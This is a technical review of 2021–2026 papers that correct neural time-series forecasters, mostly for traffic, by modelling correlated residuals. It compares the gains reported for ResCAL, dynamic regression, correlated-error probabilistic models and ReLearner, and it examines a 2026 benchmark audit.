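If correlated residuals mean a forecaster can be improved, modelling the correlation should reduce its error on new data. Between 2021 and 2024, four papers tried this with neural forecasters. Corrections based on past errors helped weak networks a lot and the best graph networks very little, unless the correction also gave the network data it had lacked. None of these papers reports a formal whiteness test before and after the correction. They show plots or average coefficients instead, so it is hard to tell how much of each gain came from removing correlation.

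### An autoregressive error term

The simplest correction assumes that part of each error carries over to the next step, so that $e_t=\rho\,e_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is unpredictable. Let f be the network and $X_t$ the reading at step t. Subtracting ρ times the previous step's equation from the current one leaves only the unpredictable noise:

$$X_t-\rho X_{t-1}=f(X_{t-1},\dots)-\rho f(X_{t-2},\dots)+\varepsilon_t .$$

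Econometricians usually fit such models by alternating between ρ and the other parameters. Sun, Lang and Boning (2021), in *Adjusting for Autocorrelated Errors in Neural Networks for Time Series*, could not train neural networks successfully that way. They instead trained ρ together with the network's weights, and replaced the two outputs of f with a single output computed from transformed readings. The forecast becomes

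$$\hat X_t=\rho X_{t-1}+f(X_{t-1}-\rho X_{t-2},\;X_{t-2}-\rho X_{t-3},\dots).$$

When ρ = 0, the adjusted network is the same as the ordinary one. Both use the same window of readings, usually 60 steps, so any gain comes from using that data better.

They tested one-step forecasts from six networks on 17 data sets. The adjustment increased the error in only four of the 102 combinations. The average reduction in root mean squared error ranged from 5.8% for AGCRN, a graph network, to 32.4% for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. Some of the errors, relative to the spread of the data, were

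| Data | LSTM | LSTM, adjusted | AGCRN | AGCRN, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road occupancy (Traffic) | 0.494 | 0.364 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| Road occupancy (PeMSD8) | 0.196 | 0.159 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Exchange rates | 0.082 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| M4 competition, daily series | 0.889 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.031 |

Over the three traffic data sets, the adjustment reduced the LSTM's error by an average of 20% and AGCRN's by about 0.1%. The adjusted LSTM was still less accurate than the unadjusted AGCRN in every comparison. Giving the LSTM more hidden units on the Traffic data reduced both the learned ρ and the benefit of the adjustment, which suggests that much of the correlation arose because the network was too simple.

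The large gains on exchange rates and daily M4 series may have another cause. When ρ is close to 1, the network forecasts the change since the last reading instead of the level (differencing), which helps if a series drifts outside the range it had during training. Sun and colleagues also tried transforming only the inputs, without the error model. On six data sets, this reduced the error of TPA, a recurrent network with attention, by 9.2%, compared with 14.4% for the full method. Much of the gain can therefore come from the transformation. Differencing doesn't explain all of the gain, though, because a learned ρ did better than a value fixed at 1.

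They measured leftover correlation by averaging the lag-1 coefficient over all series, and they proposed 0.928 as a 5% critical value. But this is the 95th percentile among their own unadjusted networks, many of which had correlated errors. The threshold for white noise would be much lower, about 0.06 for one series of 1,000 steps. An analyst who used 0.928 would ignore a correlation of 0.5, even though using that correlation could cut the mean squared error by a quarter.

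### A second network that forecasts the errors

Another approach leaves the trained forecaster unchanged and trains a smaller network to predict its errors. *Residual Correction in Real-Time Traffic Forecasting* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2022) presents one such network, ResCAL. Its inputs are recent readings and errors at all sensors, and its output is added to the original forecast. At 09:00, the newest available errors include those of the five-minute forecast made at 08:55 and the one-hour forecast made at 08:00.

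They applied it to four graph networks. The mean absolute errors 15 minutes ahead were

| Forecaster | MetrLA | MetrLA, corrected | PemsBay | PemsBay, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 3.33 | 2.98 | 2.15 | 1.46 |
| DCRNN | 3.17 | 3.05 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| Graph WaveNet | 2.88 | 2.88 | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| STAWnet | 2.87 | 2.85 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

Only STGCN, the least accurate of the four, improved greatly, and it remained less accurate than the uncorrected Graph WaveNet. Graph WaveNet did not improve on MetrLA, which is consistent with the previous section's estimate, from its C0, that using a sensor's last residual could reduce the squared error by at most 0.007%. The agreement is only rough because that estimate was for a separately trained network forecasting five minutes ahead.

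Kim and colleagues checked whether extra capacity or a longer history could explain STGCN's gain. When they gave STGCN about as many extra parameters as ResCAL has, its error on MetrLA rose to 3.43. Doubling the input window raised it to 3.46. Past errors were apparently easier for the model to use than additional raw readings.

The original forecasters were trained on squared error, but ResCAL was trained on absolute error, which is also the metric in the table. ResCAL could therefore score better just by moving forecasts from the mean towards the median. This can't explain the whole improvement, because STGCN's root mean squared error on PemsBay also fell, from 3.75 to 2.87.

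The paper emphasises larger gains at the time steps where the original forecaster did worst. At the worst 20% of steps on MetrLA, STGCN's error 15 minutes ahead fell from 15.29 to 12.77. But choosing the steps this way favours the correction, because even an alternative forecast with the same overall accuracy as the original would tend to do better where the original's errors were largest.

The evidence that ResCAL removed correlation comes from plots for two sensors, one with STGCN and the other with DCRNN. At both sensors, serial correlation fell almost to zero and lagged cross-correlation with neighbours fell sharply. A test over all 207 sensors would have shown whether these two were typical.

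### Errors from the same time last week

Zheng, Choi and Sun (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Traffic Forecasting Models with Dynamic Regression*, model correlation over time and at the same time together. Their networks forecast 12 steps at once, so the residuals at time t form a matrix $R_t$ with one row per sensor and one column per horizon. The error model is

$$R_t=A\,R_{t-\Delta}\,B+E_t .$$

The matrix A combines past errors from different sensors, and B combines errors from different horizons. For PEMS08, which records traffic flow at 170 sensors, A and B have 29,044 coefficients in total. Using a separate coefficient for every pair of entries would require about 4.2 million. The covariance of the remaining error $E_t$ represents same-time correlation and is built from one matrix for sensors and one for horizons. The method trains all these matrices along with the network.

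The delay Δ must be at least 12 steps, because more recent 12-step errors are not yet known. To choose it for PEMS08, the authors plotted the residual correlations of Graph WaveNet. Correlation was weak at lags of one hour and one day but clear at one week, or 2,016 steps. Residuals were also correlated between sensors and between horizons at the same time. After the correction, the plots showed much less lagged and same-time correlation, but the paper gives no overall measure. A whiteness test limited to lags of a few hours might have missed the weekly correlation.

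They also tested the two parts of the method separately on PEMS08:

| Version of Graph WaveNet | Mean absolute error, 5 minutes ahead | 60 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.81 | 16.74 |
| With same-time covariance only | 12.66 | 16.50 |
| With last week's errors only | 11.79 | 15.04 |
| With both | 11.66 | 14.76 |

Using last week's errors alone reduced the forecast error by 8% at five minutes ahead and 10% at one hour ahead. Modelling the same-time covariance alone reduced it by just over 1%. In theory, same-time correlation between innovations doesn't change the best point forecast, but modelling it changes how much weight training gives to each error, which can slightly improve the fitted network. The 1% reduction could also be due to chance, because each figure comes from only three training runs with no reported spread.

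The gain from using last week's errors probably came from new data. Graph WaveNet received only the last hour of readings, while the correction also used readings from a week earlier. Adding last week's readings or the day of the week to the network's inputs might have worked just as well, but Zheng and colleagues did not try this. The correlation was a sign of missing information, but an error model may not be the best way to supply it. On two other traffic data sets, where Δ was one day and one hour, Graph WaveNet's five-minute error fell by only 1.5% and 0.8%, respectively.

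### Point accuracy and joint uncertainty

A probabilistic forecaster can use correlated errors to correct its forecast and to state its uncertainty more accurately. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors*, started with a Transformer and a recurrent network called GPVar (unrelated to the GPVAR data), each of which outputs a joint normal distribution for all series. Both networks already modelled the covariance of errors at the same time step but treated errors at different steps as independent.

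The new method lets a small number of hidden factors, shared by all the series, be correlated over time. Let $\eta_{\text{obs}}$ hold the recent errors, $\Sigma_{\text{obs}}$ their covariance matrix, and $\Sigma_*$ the covariances between the next errors and the recent ones. Given the recent errors, the next errors have

$$\text{mean }\;\Sigma_*\Sigma_{\text{obs}}^{-1}\eta_{\text{obs}},\qquad \text{covariance }\;\Sigma_{t+1}-\Sigma_*\Sigma_{\text{obs}}^{-1}\Sigma_*^{\top},$$

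where $\Sigma_{t+1}$ is their covariance before taking the recent errors into account. For a single series and one past error, this is the earlier correction that adds ρ times the last residual to the next forecast.

The main measure of accuracy was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower when a forecast distribution concentrates near the true value. Averaged over nine data sets, the improvements were

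| What the measure judges | GPVar | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecasts (relative root mean squared error) | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Distribution for each series (CRPS) | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Distribution of the total over all series (CRPS-sum) | 13.8% | 6.9% |

The individual results behind these averages vary widely. On Wikipedia page views, GPVar's score for the total improved by 57% while its point error rose by 1%. On exchange rates, its score for the total got 72% worse while its point error fell by 28%. The Transformer's score for the total got 37% worse on hourly traffic. Some test periods were very short (30 time steps for hourly traffic), so individual results are weak evidence.

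Joint uncertainty estimates improved more than point accuracy on average, but Zheng and Sun included same-time correlation in both versions of each network, so this difference doesn't show its value. The 2023 experiment on PEMS08 isolated same-time correlation but measured only point accuracy. Together, the results support the prediction that same-time correlation does little for point forecasts. The prediction that it matters for joint forecasts still rests on the earlier arithmetic for intervals around a total, because none of these experiments compared joint forecasts with and without same-time covariance.

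In the paper's plots of four series per data set, residual correlations were generally weaker after the correction but did not always disappear. The method makes training much slower. On the hourly traffic data, one pass of GPVar's training took 225 seconds instead of 10.5.

### Results from 2026

*A General ReLearner* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a correction method, ReLearner, with 14 forecasters on 11 data sets. The "residual" in this method is the difference between a network's internal representation of its inputs and that of its forecast. The network processes this difference again, spreads the result between series, and adds a correction. Because the calculation doesn't use past forecast errors, ReLearner's gains don't show that correlated errors can be used to improve forecasts.

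On PEMS08, ReLearner reduced Graph WaveNet's mean absolute error, averaged over the next hour, from 18.03 to 17.96. The benchmark audit by Martin and colleagues, from August 2026, lists a published error of 14.67 for the same network on the same data. Differences in training and setup therefore affected the error far more than the correction did, so a comparison depends heavily on the baseline model's error.

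The audit includes a more direct test of what errors contain. Martin and colleagues fitted a linear autoregression with a daily cycle to each sensor separately. They then trained Graph WaveNet to correct this linear model, using its past errors as input. Average errors over the next hour were

| Data | Linear model | Linear model corrected by Graph WaveNet | Graph WaveNet alone (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
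| MetrLA | 3.75 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| PemsBay | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| PEMS03 | 17.08 | 14.38 | 14.59 |
| PEMS04 | 22.01 | 18.46 | 18.80 |
| PEMS07 | 24.52 | 20.21 | 20.44 |
| PEMS08 | 17.90 | 13.95 | 14.67 |

Correcting the linear model's residuals reduced its error by 16% to 23%, so they contained a lot of usable information. But the combination was slightly worse than Graph WaveNet alone on the two speed data sets, and only 1% to 5% better on the four flow data sets. Those gains are uncertain because the last column comes from a different set of training runs. According to the audit's text, the corrected models consistently beat all others on flow data, but its own table shows lower errors for a graph network called D²STGNN on PEMS04 and PEMS07.

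### When neighbours add information

The improvement over a linear model for each sensor doesn't show that neighbours helped, because Graph WaveNet can also learn nonlinear patterns in a sensor's own past. A better comparison is between D²STGNN and STID, a network that uses no readings from other sensors. Both know the day of the week. The audit lists these published errors:

| Data | STID, own past only | D²STGNN, with neighbours | Reduction |
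|---|---|---|---|
| MetrLA | 3.12 | 2.88 | 7.7% |
| PemsBay | 1.56 | 1.52 | 2.6% |
| PEMS03 | 15.33 | 14.63 | 4.6% |
| PEMS04 | 18.35 | 18.32 | 0.2% |
| PEMS07 | 19.61 | 19.49 | 0.6% |
| PEMS08 | 14.21 | 14.10 | 0.8% |

The two networks also differ in other ways, so these figures are only a rough guide to what neighbours contribute. Neighbours seem to help on MetrLA and PEMS03 and to add almost nothing on the last three data sets. The earlier experiments with different choices of neighbours also showed that other sensors hold usable information on MetrLA.

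The results were also mixed on data other than traffic. For weekly chickenpox cases in 20 places, the audit's best model was an LSTM that corrected a linear seasonal model without using neighbours. Its mean squared error was 0.713, compared with 0.722 for a graph network that made the same kind of correction. This difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. For daily visits to 1,068 Wikipedia pages, Graph WaveNet had an error of 0.431, about 3% lower than that of the best model that didn't use neighbours.

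A graph network can fail to improve on a single-series model even when the neighbours are informative. Martin and colleagues simulated series with known coefficients, so they could calculate exactly how much the neighbours' past values could reduce the error. When neighbours affected each other with a delay of one step, the graph network T-GCN achieved 88% of the possible gain over a linear single-series model. Its average over delays of one to ten steps was −133%, which means it did much worse than the linear model.

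The cause was that T-GCN passes a sensor's own reading and its neighbours' readings through the same weights. With separate weights, the average rose to 84%. An analyst who had tried only the original T-GCN could have mistaken usable lagged cross-correlation for unpredictable noise. The earlier check on neighbours' past residuals does not depend on a network's design, provided the check covers enough lags.
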